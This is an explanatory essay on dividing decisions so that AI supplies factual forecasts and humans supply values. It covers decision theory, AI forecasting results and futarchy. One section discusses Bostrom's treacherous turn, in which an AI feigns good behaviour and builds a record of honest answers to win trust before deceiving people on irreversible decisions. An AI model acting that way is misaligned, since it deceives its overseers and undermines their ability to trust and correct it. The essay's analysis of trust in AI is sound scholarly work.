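# Can AI decide the facts while humans decide the values?

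## What does it mean to leave facts to AI and values to humans?

Most practical decisions combine factual judgements and value judgements. A factual judgement concerns what is the case or what would happen, and careful people usually give it as a probability, such as the chance of rain tomorrow or the chance that a drug will shrink a tumour. A value judgement concerns which outcomes are better, and by how much. In one proposal for living with very capable artificial intelligence (AI), AI makes the factual judgements, humans make the value judgements, and the decision comes from combining the two.

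The proposal matters most for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. People living alongside such a system would have little reason to prefer their own forecasts to the AI's, but they might still want to decide what their cities, laws and lives are for. This division of labour seems to offer them both better predictions and continued control.

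Whether a judgement is about facts or values doesn't depend on how certain it is. Simonsen, in *Simon, Administrative Behavior*, quotes the political scientist Herbert Simon, who defined values as "ought's, however certain" and facts as "is'es, however conjectural". So a guess about sea level in 2100 is a factual judgement, however uncertain, and "cruelty is wrong" is a value judgement even though hardly anyone doubts it.

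### How the two judgements combine

Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, has a standard formula for combining them, called expected utility:

EU(a) = sum of P(outcome given a) × U(outcome)

Here *a* is an action, P(outcome given a) is the probability of an outcome if someone takes that action, and U(outcome) is its utility, a number for how good or bad it would be. For each action, one multiplies each possible outcome's utility by its probability and adds up the results. The best action is the one with the highest total. Under the division of labour, AI supplies the probabilities and humans supply the utilities.

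Suppose a city must decide whether to build a flood barrier. The barrier costs 10 units and always holds, preventing a loss of 100 if the river floods. Building costs the city 10 whether or not the river floods, so its expected utility is −10. The expected utility of not building is −100 times the chance of a flood.

| Chance of a flood (from the AI) | Loss from a flood (from the residents) | EU of not building | EU of building | Better choice |
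|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | −5 | −10 | Do not build |
| 15% | 100 | −15 | −10 | Build |
| 5% | 300 | −15 | −10 | Build |

If the AI raises its estimate from 5% to 15%, the city should build. The city should also build if the estimate stays at 5% but the residents value the threatened district at 300, perhaps because it holds the old town and they think money could never replace it. Either change triples the expected loss, so either party can reverse the choice alone. In general, the city should build when the probability exceeds 10 divided by the loss, which gives a threshold of 10% for a loss of 100 and about 3.3% for a loss of 300.

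The example also shows that the residents have to provide more than a ranking of outcomes. In every row of the table, they would rank dry streets with no bill first, dry streets with a bill second, and a flood last, but that ranking does not settle whether to build. The city also needs to know how much worse a flood is than a bill, which is much harder to say than "protect the district".

The AI also has to supply more than a single number, because the formula uses the probability of each outcome *given* each action, and real barriers sometimes fail. If the chance of flooding is 12% and the barrier holds in only four floods out of five, the expected utility of building is −12.4, against −12 for not building, so the city should not build, though it should if the barrier were perfect.

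### Where the idea comes from

The usual starting point is a paragraph in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740) by the Scottish philosopher David Hume. He noticed that writers on morality reason about what is the case and then move, without explanation, to what ought to be. It seemed to him "altogether inconceivable" that anyone could deduce the second from the first. Just before this, he had considered a wilful murder. He wrote that however you examine it, you will find motives, volitions and thoughts, but you will not find the vice until you look inward, at your own disapproval.

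Philosophers still disagree about what Hume meant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, the dominant reading in the twentieth century was that no set of purely factual premises entails an evaluative conclusion. R. M. Hare and others endorse this thesis under the name "Hume's Law". Some interpreters think Hume made a weaker claim, that people need feelings of approval and disapproval to acquire moral ideas, but can infer particular moral conclusions from facts once they have those ideas.

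How much work would be left for humans depends on the reading. If Hume's Law holds, an AI with perfect knowledge of rivers, budgets and human psychology still could not deduce from that knowledge alone that the city ought to build. On the weaker reading, it might deduce many particular verdicts if humans had first supplied the underlying approvals. But neither reading shows that the missing premise has to come from a human, because Hume's point is about which conclusions follow from which premises. An AI could in principle add an "ought" of its own, so the claim that humans should supply it needs a separate argument.

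The German sociologist Max Weber distinguished the scientist's job from that of the person making a choice, whereas Hume had distinguished between kinds of proposition. In *Objectivity in Social Science and Social Policy* (1904), Weber wrote that a scientist can help someone who faces a choice by estimating whether the available means will achieve the end, what else they will bring about, and what the end will sacrifice in terms of other values. The scientist can also examine the values themselves, by spelling out the standards on which the person's aims rest and testing them for consistency. But Weber left the weighing and choosing to "the acting, willing person".

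This gives the expert more to do than supply probabilities. An AI adviser on Weber's model could tell the residents that a figure of 300 for this district fits badly with the 50 they gave last year to a similar district across the river, but it could not tell them which figure to change.

Weber's lecture *Politics as Vocation* (1919) assigns the two roles to different people. The official may object to an order, but if the superior insists, the official's honour lies in carrying it out as conscientiously as if he agreed with it. The political leader takes a stand and is personally responsible for it, and he cannot pass that responsibility to anyone else. On this view, if AI takes the official's place, the humans who gave the order remain responsible for the outcome. But Weber also described how expertly trained officials had gradually turned princes into dilettantes, who kept the recognised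 right to decide (formal authority) but lost effective control over decisions (real authority).

Herbert Simon, who later worked on artificial intelligence, made the distinction central to the study of organisations. In *Administrative Behavior*, first published in 1947, Simon (1997) treated a decision as a conclusion that people draw from factual premises and value premises. He arranged decisions in a hierarchy in which each decision implements the one above it, up to a relatively final aim. For example, a walker tenses a muscle to take a step, takes the step to reach a mailbox, and goes to the mailbox to send a letter.

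Simon gives an example from city government, the opening of a new street. The planners need to know the purposes of the street and the values it affects, including speed, safety, property values, and who pays. They also need technical knowledge, such as how long each kind of pavement lasts and what each route would cost. Their decision depends on how much weight they give each objective and how far they expect each plan to achieve it, which is close to the expected utility formula in words.

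He warned that problems do not reach an administrator with facts and values "neatly sorted". A police department treats catching criminals partly as an end in itself and partly as a means of protecting citizens and deterring other offenders. The flood example also mixes the two, because a "loss of 100" combines a fact, how many homes would flood, with a value judgment, how bad that would be.

Simon's sense of "factual" is also broader than the one at the start of this section. He called judgements "value judgments" so far as they lead towards the choice of final goals, and "factual judgments" so far as they involve carrying those goals out. By that definition, choosing *how* to protect the district is a factual judgement. Someone who agrees to leave the facts to AI may therefore be agreeing only to let it make forecasts, or also to let it choose how to carry out people's goals.

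### A current statement

The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2025), in *How to Define the Enduring Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*, draws the line between "fact-based" and "judgment-based" decisions. If an AI were demonstrably better than a doctor at reading a test result and diagnosing cancer, he writes, a patient would immediately choose the AI. But the question of proper immigration policy has no single right answer and depends on what a society values. He expects machines to help even there, perhaps by implementing rules that people have worked out and returning the hard cases to them.

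Schneier uses chess to show where he thinks fact-based work is heading. Humans were the best players until the 1990s, when the computer Deep Blue beat the top human player. For some years afterwards, a good player working with a good computer could beat either one alone, but now the best computer wins on its own. Chess suits his argument unusually well because the rules fix what counts as winning and nobody has to weigh one aim against another.

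AI has moved well beyond board games. In a *Guardian* essay, Schneier (2026) described a "deluge" of software vulnerabilities that AI models were finding and exploiting, and predicted the same for other systems of rules. These models are not superintelligent, but they are already skilled at answering factual questions on which money and security depend.

Schneier sorts whole decisions into two groups, while Simon separates the facts from the values within each decision. Simon's approach seems more accurate. Whether a tumour is cancerous is a factual question, but whether to operate depends partly on how the patient weighs a longer life against a painful treatment, so handing all of cancer care to AI would take away choices that belong to patients. Immigration policy involves values, but it also rests on many factual questions, such as how a rule would affect wages or how many people would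 apply. If people kept all of it for themselves, they would lose good forecasts.

### Three strengths of the proposal

"AI decides the facts" can describe arrangements that leave very different amounts to AI. Humans are at the top of Simon's hierarchy in all of them, but they control more of the hierarchy in some than in others.

**AI advises on facts.** The AI tells the city council that the chance of a flood is 15% and gives its reasons. The council may accept the figure, commission a rival forecast, or side with a local engineer who says 5%. Humans keep full control, since they make the value judgements and also decide which factual judgements to believe. The drawback is that the council may reject the AI's forecast even when it is the better one. A council that does not want to spend the money can adopt the lower number, and nobody can tell from the vote whether it doubted the forecast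 or cared little about the district.

**AI's factual findings are binding.** A law could require the council to use the AI's figure. This is compulsory deference, where deference means adopting another's judgement in place of one's own. According to Simon, a person accepts authority by letting another's decision guide them without examining its merits. He noted that authority can run upward. For example, an executive who lets a secretary choose the file cabinets, and does not re-examine the choice, accepts the secretary's authority. Likewise, the council would rank above the AI but accept its authority about the river. The council would still set the values and keep the power to repeal the law, but it could not dispute the figure in a particular case.

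Binding findings would make value judgements easier to see. At a 15% chance of flooding, refusing to build makes sense only if the loss is below about 67 units (10 divided by 0.15). A council that votes no has in effect valued the district at less than that, and the residents can challenge that valuation. But the AI's mistakes would also go straight into the decision. If the evidence supports 5% and the AI reports 15%, a city that values the district at 100 will build a barrier it should not have built.

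**AI also chooses the means.** In the strongest version, humans set only the ends. The residents say how bad various losses would be, and the AI chooses between a barrier, an upstream reservoir and moving people to higher ground. Similarly, in Robin Hanson's futarchy, voters choose a measure of welfare and betting markets choose the policies expected to raise it. One of the Asilomar AI Principles, a set of 23 guidelines for beneficial AI, also has humans choose the ends, as well as whether and how to delegate decisions "to accomplish human-chosen objectives". *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* (Conn, 2017) illustrates this principle with driving. Most people let a map application choose the route, but they may not want the car to choose the destination.

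In this arrangement, humans decide the top layer of the hierarchy and, if the Asilomar principle is followed, whether to delegate at all. The AI decides everything below that layer. Human organisations already work somewhat like this, and Simon thought they had to if officials were to be accountable. A fire chief, for example, receives the goal from above and is not free to decide that parks matter more than fire trucks.

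But a fire chief also brings a lot of shared understanding to the job. The psychologist Joshua Greene, whom Conn interviewed, asked about flexible, open-ended machines, "how do you delegate anything without delegating everything?" An employer who tells someone to solve a problem does not add that they must not murder anybody, because both already understand that. If residents put numbers on houses and money but forget the wetland beside the river, they give it a weight of zero, and an AI that maximises their stated utility will drain it if doing so gains even one unit.

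Simon saw a human version of this in a recreation department whose programme concentrates on athletics for adolescent boys. The programme gives that aim real weight in practice, whether or not the administrator meant it to. Whoever chooses the means also weighs the ends, at least where the people above them have left the ends vague. One remedy is to state the ends completely, but nobody knows how to do that for a city. The other is to rely on the AI's alignment, the degree to which its aims match those of the people it serves. A well-aligned AI would spare the wetland without being told, but it would still be making a value judgement in doing so.

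## Why would anyone leave factual judgements to AI?

People might let AI advise them, bind them or choose the means for them, in each case mainly because they expect its factual judgements to be more accurate than their own. The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned this expectation into a rule, the principle of epistemic deference ("epistemic" means to do with knowledge), in chapter 13 of *Superintelligence* (2014), his book on the dangers of very capable AI. As the EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference* words it, a superintelligence's beliefs are more likely to be true than ours, so "humanity should defer to it whenever feasible".

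People already defer to weather forecasts. Someone who has only glanced out of the window and then hears that the weather service puts the chance of rain at 80% will usually adopt that estimate. She only has to think the service is right more often than she is. Bostrom extends this reasoning to almost any subject.

The principle is only a rule of thumb, because an adviser that is more accurate on average can still be the wrong one to obey in some decisions. Deference also requires that people can find out what the superintelligence believes, which may differ from what it tells them.

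### When is it rational to let an expert decide?

In 2021, the philosopher Kevin Dorst and co-authors proved a theorem that makes the first point precise. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI. Suppose a person has a decision to make, and an expert shares her values but has different beliefs. She doesn't know in advance what the expert believes. She can choose for herself, using her own probabilities, or let the expert choose.

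By the theorem, she should be willing to hand over every possible decision if and only if she has "total trust" in the expert:

E(X, given that the expert expects X to be at least t) ≥ t, for every quantity X and every number t

Here E is her own expectation, the average of the possible values of X weighted by her probabilities. X can be any quantity, such as the height of a river or the payoff from a barrier. If she learns that the expert expects the river to reach at least four metres, she must expect at least four metres too. She needn't copy the expert's figure, and might expect five.

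Herrmann and colleagues illustrate this with two possible states of the world, which we can picture as a wet season and a dry one. A farmer thinks each is 50% likely. She can plant rice, which gains 1 in a wet season and loses 1 in a dry one, or millet, which does the reverse. An AI will put the chance of a wet season at 80% if the season will in fact be wet, and at 10% if it will be dry.

| Coming season | AI's chance of wet | AI's expected payoff from rice | AI's expected payoff from millet | AI's choice | Actual payoff |
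|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet | 80% | 0.6 | −0.6 | Rice | 1 |
| Dry | 10% | −0.8 | 0.8 | Millet | 1 |

By her own probabilities, the farmer expects 0 from either crop. If she lets the AI choose, she gets 1 whichever season comes, even though the AI is never certain. She also has total trust in the AI. For example, if she learns that the AI expects at least 0.6 from rice, she can work out that the season will be wet, so she expects 1 from rice.

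Greater accuracy isn't enough to justify deferring to the AI, as a small change to the example shows. Suppose the AI overestimates rain, giving an 80% chance before a wet season and 60% before a dry one. It still beats the farmer, who always answers 50%, on the Brier score, a standard measure that squares the difference between a forecast and what happened (1 or 0). The AI averages 0.20 and the farmer 0.25, where lower is better. Now suppose there is a third option, leaving the field empty for a certain payoff of 0.1. The AI will plant rice in both cases, because even a 60% chance of rain gives rice an expected payoff of 0.2. The farmer expects a payoff of only 0 from always planting rice, so she should keep this decision and leave the field empty. The AI's beliefs are more accurate than hers, as Bostrom's principle requires, but she would still lose by deferring to it.

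Herrmann and colleagues think people rarely have grounds for total trust in an AI, but letting it make one kind of decision requires less trust. In another of their examples, a person must accept or refuse a bet that gains 1 − x if it rains and loses x if it doesn't. She thinks rain is 50% likely. The AI will put the chance of rain at either 60% or 40%, but she considers it so underconfident that she would treat 60% as proof of rain and 40% as proof of a dry day. Whatever the value of x, she does at least as well by letting the AI choose as by choosing based on her own 50% estimate.

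But she could do even better by hearing the forecast and then choosing herself. If x is 0.9, an AI that puts rain at 60% refuses the bet, while she, having heard "60%", would accept it and win 0.1. The theorem compares handing over a decision with making it without knowing what the expert thinks. Someone who could always interpret a forecast correctly would never need to be bound by it. So the argument for binding findings also depends on how well people use advice, which is a question for experiments.

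(The theorem also assumes shared values, and delegation becomes much harder to justify once the AI's values differ.)

### How accurate are AI forecasts?

Forecasting tournaments are the clearest test of factual judgement, because nobody knows the answers beforehand and events later settle them. The human standard is the superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record in such tournaments.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuously updated test of AI forecasting. The test asks about events whose outcomes are still unknown, so no AI can have seen the answers in training, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Half of a forecaster's overall score comes from "market" questions, which often concern one-off events and which the institute takes from prediction platforms such as Polymarket. The other half comes from "dataset" questions,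 which the institute generates automatically from sources such as share prices and economic statistics.

In July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the ForecastBench test, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and combines forecasts from several models. It also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which no AI had done before.

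"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". The institute tested the hypothesis that each system was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters and got p-values of 0.41 for Cassi AI and about 0.15 for the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. These p-values are too high to rule out equal accuracy, but the superforecasters could still be modestly more accurate.

Another weakness of the comparison is that the superforecasters last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024. The institute estimates statistically how they would do on later questions, and it acknowledges that this estimate grows less reliable with time. It planned a new round of human predictions for autumn 2026. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result, objected in *Not So Fast* (2026) that AI was being compared with people who had stopped taking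 part two years earlier.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids this problem by having people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time. It compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The scores below come from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. A negative score means the humans did better, and zero means a tie.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
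|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The gap in summer 2026 was tiny compared with the variation between questions (p = 0.935), but four of the ten human professionals finished above every bot.

AI has also won an open forecasting competition, the seasonal Metaculus Cup. A bot took first place for the first time on 5 September 2026, as the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports. In a field of hundreds, other bots came second and fifth, and humans came third and fourth. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond a cruise ship's passengers. Entrants earned the most points by staying closest to the true answer for longest. The winner's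 developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the bot.

The Cup is weaker evidence than it looks, because the people who enter are not necessarily the world's best. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose writer works with one of the AI forecasting companies, likens such results to exhibition matches. Together, the 2026 results suggest that the best AI systems are about as accurate as the best people on questions of this kind, but they don't yet show that AI is clearly better.

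AI forecasts are already much cheaper and faster than human ones. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to the Hindustan Times, whereas FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Telling the Future describes an AI reading election results in Amharic to answer one question and following Vatican newsletters for another. A city that could not afford a panel of experts for each planning decision could afford an AI, and might reasonably defer to it even if it was only as good as the panel.

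How far AI can surpass humans at forecasting depends partly on how predictable the world is. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026) discusses a study that Daniel Reeves co-authored in 2010, in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% for sports and 6% for film revenues. If the remaining error is pure chance, even a superintelligence could do little better. But sports leagues try to keep matches close, which makes sport unusually hard to predict, and the post puts the chance that AI will go far beyond top humans at about 70%. If it doesn't, people who defer to a superintelligence about elections or oil prices will be only slightly more accurate.

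### Do people improve on AI's answers?

If people used AI forecasts perfectly, they would lose nothing by making the final judgement themselves. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) tested something close to this by pooling the results of 106 experiments. On average, a human and an AI working together did worse than whichever of them was better alone. Combining them improved the results when the human was better alone and worsened them when the AI was. The experiments dated from 2020 to 2023, when AI systems were much weaker than today's.

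It is hard to improve on a good adviser by overriding it. Suppose an AI answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and a person reverses 20 of its answers. If she picks them at random, she will correct about two mistakes and spoil about 18 right answers, leaving about 74 correct. Just to match the AI's score of 90, her 20 reversals would have to include all ten of its mistakes. A more accurate AI would make fewer mistakes, so she would have to be even better at spotting them.

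ForecastBench provides newer evidence of a similar kind. It gives forecasters the current market price with each market question, so they have to decide whether to depart from an already good estimate. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 forecasters with that price as of 11 August 2026. Among those with enough results to test, 442 did worse than the price, and none demonstrably beat it after a correction for the number of tests. The superforecasters' median and Cassi AI's system came closest.

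Most of these forecasters are AI systems, so the result isn't specifically about human stubbornness. Still, even the superforecasters did not demonstrably improve on the market price, which they could have copied. The finding also weakens the claim of parity on market questions, because a system can score well on them partly by repeating the market price.

If the AI is more accurate, a council that overrides its flood forecasts may therefore do worse than one that accepts them automatically. But while people and AI are roughly level, as they seem to be in the tournaments of 2026, each may catch errors the other misses. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the start-up Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that he treats his company's AI as another professional forecaster who helps him improve his own predictions. This seems sensible for now, but the experiments Vaccaro and her co-authors collected suggest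 it would start to reduce accuracy once the AI was well ahead.

### What do good scores leave untested?

Tournament questions have to resolve soon so that they can be scored. The Metaculus Cup has a horizon of about four months. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) points out that most of the ForecastBench questions resolved so far are those with the shortest horizons. Decisions about a flood barrier may depend on much longer forecasts, since the barrier might stand for eighty years.

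Forecasting gets harder the further away an event is, even for the best people. The Hindustan Times describes 2015 research by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, who found that superforecasters could judge events 300 days away about as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. That is a large advantage, but still covers less than a year. Riviere believes that humans keep an edge over AI on forecasts several years ahead, though competent AI forecasters haven't existed for long enough to check.

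Researchers can test an AI's forecasts without waiting for events to happen by giving it only information from before some past date and asking it to "predict" what happened next. Some have claimed, based on such tests, that AI beats superforecasters. *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a review of the evidence, casts doubt on those claims because knowledge of the outcome easily leaks into the test.

Another gap is that most tournament questions are about whether something will happen, while a decision depends on what would follow from each action. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tried AI systems on conditional questions (if this happens, how likely is that?) about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind top superforecasters.

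Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead someone who has to act. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of asking whether the economy will be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. The answer might be yes only because a bad economy would help them win. Similarly, cities tend to build flood barriers where the danger is greatest, so a flood could be likely in a city that builds one even if every barrier works. The council needs to know what difference the barrier would make.

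Nobody can score an answer to that question directly, because the city either builds or doesn't, and we never see what the other choice would have led to. The institute is trying to solve this problem with Freeciv, a computer game about running a civilisation. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision, and play it out many times to see the effect. Success in Freeciv would be encouraging, but it might not carry over to a real city, which doesn't have a game's fixed rules.

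Forecasters with excellent general records have also repeatedly failed on at least one subject, AI itself. According to Astral Codex Ten, top human and AI forecasters have underestimated its progress every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem (one of a set of famous open questions in mathematics) that year. These failures might be a single run of bad luck, since AI capabilities tend to rise together and one wrong guess about the trend would spoil many forecasts. Or estimating from past frequencies, which works well in most fields, might fail when a field is changing this quickly. If so, good scores elsewhere would be little guide to how far we should trust AI on a future that AI is transforming.

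None of this shows that AI would be worse than people at long-range or causal questions. Humans have no proven record on them either, and a superintelligence would presumably reason better about them than today's systems do. But a council that deferred to a superintelligence on an eighty-year forecast would be relying on its general ability, with hardly any record of success at such forecasts. The council might also check the AI's reasoning, if it had some way to follow arguments too difficult for its own members.

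### Can people trust a mind they cannot assess?

A record of success is also weaker evidence when an AI might be choosing how it appears. Elsewhere in *Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI with hostile aims behaves well during testing and reveals those aims only when people can no longer stop it. If that could happen, good behaviour in tests doesn't establish that an AI is safe.

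The legal scholar John Danaher, in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), compares this warning to an argument in the philosophy of religion. Some people argue that God probably doesn't exist, because the world contains suffering that seems to serve no purpose. "Sceptical theists" answer that God may have reasons beyond human understanding, so the fact that suffering seems pointless is no evidence that it is. Bostrom likewise denies that an AI is probably benevolent just because it seems so. In both arguments, the reason is that our minds are too limited to judge a greater mind by what we observe.

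Critics of sceptical theism reply that it undermines even obvious judgements. Suppose a believer walking in the woods finds a child tied to a tree and bleeding to death. If she really thinks that terrible suffering may serve goods she cannot imagine, she cannot tell whether a rescue would prevent an evil or frustrate a greater good. Danaher thinks the treacherous turn may raise a similar problem. People who take it seriously could no longer tell whether the benefits they seem to get from AI are real in the long run.

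His argument concerns Bostrom's warning, but it is also a problem for deference. Suppose a superintelligence tells the council to abandon the old town, and every local engineer finds the forecast incredible. If the council counts their disbelief as evidence against the forecast, it has stopped deferring. But it could end up accepting anything the AI says if it treats such disbelief as a sign of human limits. The council would normally settle the matter by looking at the AI's past accuracy, but on Bostrom's account an AI may have built up that record in order to be believed now. Total trust doesn't help, because it concerns what the expert believes, and the council knows only what the AI reports.

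The best reply comes from Danaher himself, though he doesn't finally endorse it. The claim that no run of good behaviour can support trust in an AI resembles Hume's point that no number of past sunrises can prove that the sun will rise tomorrow. Hume was right that we lack proof, but it is still reasonable to expect the sunrise. Danaher adds that if an AI could also hide its intelligence, we would have to worry that even self-driving cars were biding their time. He suspects that the debate gives mere possibilities too much weight. To defer to an AI, we need only a good enough chance that it is honest.

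How good that chance must be depends on how much harm a betrayal would do, as the farmer's case shows. Suppose the AI will deliberately plant the wrong crop with probability *q*. Letting it choose is then worth 1 − 2*q*, which is more than the 0 she expects from planting on her own judgement as long as *q* is below 50%. But if she would lose 100 from a betrayal instead of 1, letting the AI choose is worth 1 − 101*q*, and she should refuse once *q* rises above about 1%.

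Danaher's reply therefore works best for ordinary decisions. An AI cannot fake a long run of correct forecasts about a river, because people can check each one against the river's actual level, and a false forecast about next month's level would do limited damage before people noticed. The reply works much less well for irreversible decisions. An AI that meant to deceive people would have most reason to do it there, and it would answer many smaller questions honestly beforehand to gain their trust.

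## How could a society keep the two kinds of decision apart?

An AI adviser has less reason to deceive people if it loses money on false forecasts, or if rival AIs gain by correcting them. Robin Hanson's futarchy and Vitalik Buterin's plan to use AI as an engine that humans steer both rely on this kind of competition to divide facts from values. More technical proposals try to make an AI's work checkable, or to build an AI that has no goals it could advance by deceiving people. Economists have also modelled the division of labour to find out what human judgement would be worth once prediction became cheap.

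### Futarchy

Hanson, an economist, first posted the idea of using betting markets to guide specific decisions in April 1996, as he recalls in *My Best Idea* (2026). The idea became futarchy when applied to government. In the version Hanson describes in *Futarchy*, elected representatives define a measure of national welfare and check it after the fact. Speculators bet on how each proposed policy would affect that measure, and a proposal becomes law when the bets clearly indicate that it would raise welfare.

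Hanson argues that countries often adopt harmful policies even though some people know better at the time. He thinks putting those experts in charge wouldn't help, because they might serve themselves and would soon stop being the relevant experts. A betting market pays whoever turns out to be right, and people who overrate their knowledge lose money until they stop betting. He notes that orange juice futures prices have improved on government weather forecasts, and that betting markets predicted Hewlett Packard's printer sales better than the company's official forecasts did. The speculators don't have to be human, so the scheme could also be used to get factual judgements from AI.

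Hanson would start the welfare measure with GDP, the value of what a country produces, and add things like health, leisure, inequality and the environment. His more detailed academic account, *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* (2013), covers thirty-three design issues.

In the city with the flood barrier, the residents' representatives might define a welfare index from 0 to 100 that combines incomes, health and the condition of the old town. Officials would measure it in ten years. Traders could buy two contracts that each pay one cent per point of the index, one only if the city builds the barrier and the other only if it doesn't. Traders would get their money back on the contract whose condition isn't met.

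| Contract | Price today | Outcome if the city builds and the index reaches 66 |
|---|---|---|
| Index if the city builds | 62 cents | Pays 66 cents, a gain of 4 |
| Index if the city does not build | 57 cents | Returns the 57 cents |

The "build" contract costs five cents more, so the city builds. A trader who thought the index would reach only 50 with a barrier could have sold that contract at 62 cents and expected to make 12 cents. Enough such sales would have pushed its price below the other contract's.

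Nobody votes on the barrier itself, but a resident who hates it can campaign to change the index. Anything the index leaves out has no protection.

### Do the prices measure what a policy would do?

Astral Codex Ten's warning about conditional forecasts also applies to these prices, and it matters more here because futarchy turns the forecasts directly into law. Anders_H's *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015) gives an early general version of the objection, with an example in which a society run by futarchy makes the wrong choice. The blogger Dynomight raised the objection again in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025).

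Suppose an old dam upstream has an 80% chance of being sound and a 20% chance of being weak. The barrier would add five points to the index in either case. The council has a confidential report on the dam, and traders know that the council will build the barrier only if the dam is weak according to the report.

| State of the dam | Index without barrier | Index with barrier | What the council does |
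|---|---|---|---|
| Sound (80%) | 70 | 75 | Does not build |
| Weak (20%) | 30 | 35 | Builds |

The "build" contract will trade at 35 cents, because the city will build only if the dam is weak. The other contract will trade at 70 cents. Anyone who took the gap between these prices as the barrier's effect would conclude that it subtracts 35 points, when it actually adds five. The traders have correctly worked out what the council's decision would reveal about the dam.

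Dynomight gives the example of Tesla's chair deciding whether to fire Elon Musk. Traders might think a new chief executive would do slightly better, but also suspect that the chair would fire Musk only if she had come to hate him and meant to wreck the company. The share price conditional on firing him would then be low, even though firing him would help.

One remedy is to let the prices alone determine the decision, so that it can't reveal anything the council knows. This works in the dam example, where traders who know only the odds would price building at 67 and not building at 62, giving the correct difference of 5. But Dynomight argues that the remedy can still fail if traders might learn more before the market closes.

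His example involves two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin that has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Each coin has its own market, and someone flips the coin whose price is higher when trading ends. Contracts on that coin pay $1 if it lands heads, and traders in the other market get their money back. Coin A is slightly more likely to land heads, but a contract on coin B is worth more if the truth about coin B is likely to come out before trading ends. If coin B always lands heads, its price will rise, someone will flip it and the contract will pay $1. If it always lands tails, its price will collapse and the trader will get a refund.

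Bolton Bailey turned this thought experiment into a real market, in which the organisers revealed coin B's nature a day before trading closed. Traders did price coin B well above coin A before that, according to Dynomight's account, which Hanson quotes in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*. But the prices were right by the close, so the early distortion did no harm.

Dynomight then changed the timing so that it could do harm. On each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes at once and a 1 in 30 chance that the organisers reveal coin B's nature. Either event is therefore equally likely to come first. We can work out the price U, in dollars, at which a contract on coin B breaks even before anyone knows which kind of coin it is:

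U = ½ × 0.59 + ½ × (0.59 × 1 + 0.41 × U)

The first term covers the case where the market closes before coin B's nature is revealed, so someone flips the coin without knowing it. The second covers the case where the reveal comes first, which leads to either a certain $1 or a refund of U. Solving for U gives about 74 cents, well above coin A's 60. So if the market closes first, coin B gets flipped even though it is the worse choice.

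The mistake is trivial with these numbers, because 59% is almost as good as 60%. But the same calculation shows that coin B would have a higher price than coin A whenever coin B's chance of being the always-heads coin exceeded about 43%. A government relying on such prices could pick an option with a 45% chance of success over one with a 60% chance.

Dynomight also proved that no change to the payouts can fix this in general, as long as traders get refunds when the price ends up too low. With refunds, a trader's beliefs about how a policy would have turned out in those cases never affect her profit, so two traders could disagree completely about those outcomes and still be willing to pay the same price.

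One commenter on Dynomight's post argued that the market still tends to choose the best policy, even though the prices of unlikely policies are unreliable. Traders can safely overpay for a policy that will probably lose, because they expect a refund, but once it looks likely to win they risk losing the refund and will sell. That seems right when no more information is coming. But in the version with random timing, the chance of a later reveal keeps coin B's price high even though the market might close at any moment.

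### Hanson's reply

Hanson agrees that both coin markets produce badly biased prices and that acting on them naively would be a mistake. He says he has discussed the problem since 1999, and he attributes it to new information appearing after traders set prices but before someone decides. He advises avoiding that order. For the coins with random timing, he would hold a market just before each moment when the decision might be made, with three options: flip coin A, flip coin B, or wait. The price of waiting would then reflect the value of learning more, which would no longer inflate the price of coin B.

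Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias* gives further remedies. The city can let the market decide directly, or allow people with inside knowledge to trade, so that prices include what they know. It can announce exactly when it will decide. It can also randomly reject about 5% of the proposals it would otherwise have accepted. Traders would learn nothing about the state of the world from a random rejection, so they could estimate more reliably what happens without a policy. Hanson acknowledges that estimates for the policies the city adopts could still be biased.

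He also thinks serious errors are uncommon. In his example, a company that followed the market would wrongly keep its chief executive, but he designed this as a worst case and found that most other patterns he tried caused little trouble. He wants laboratory experiments to settle the matter, since people's behavior is more complicated than the theory assumes.

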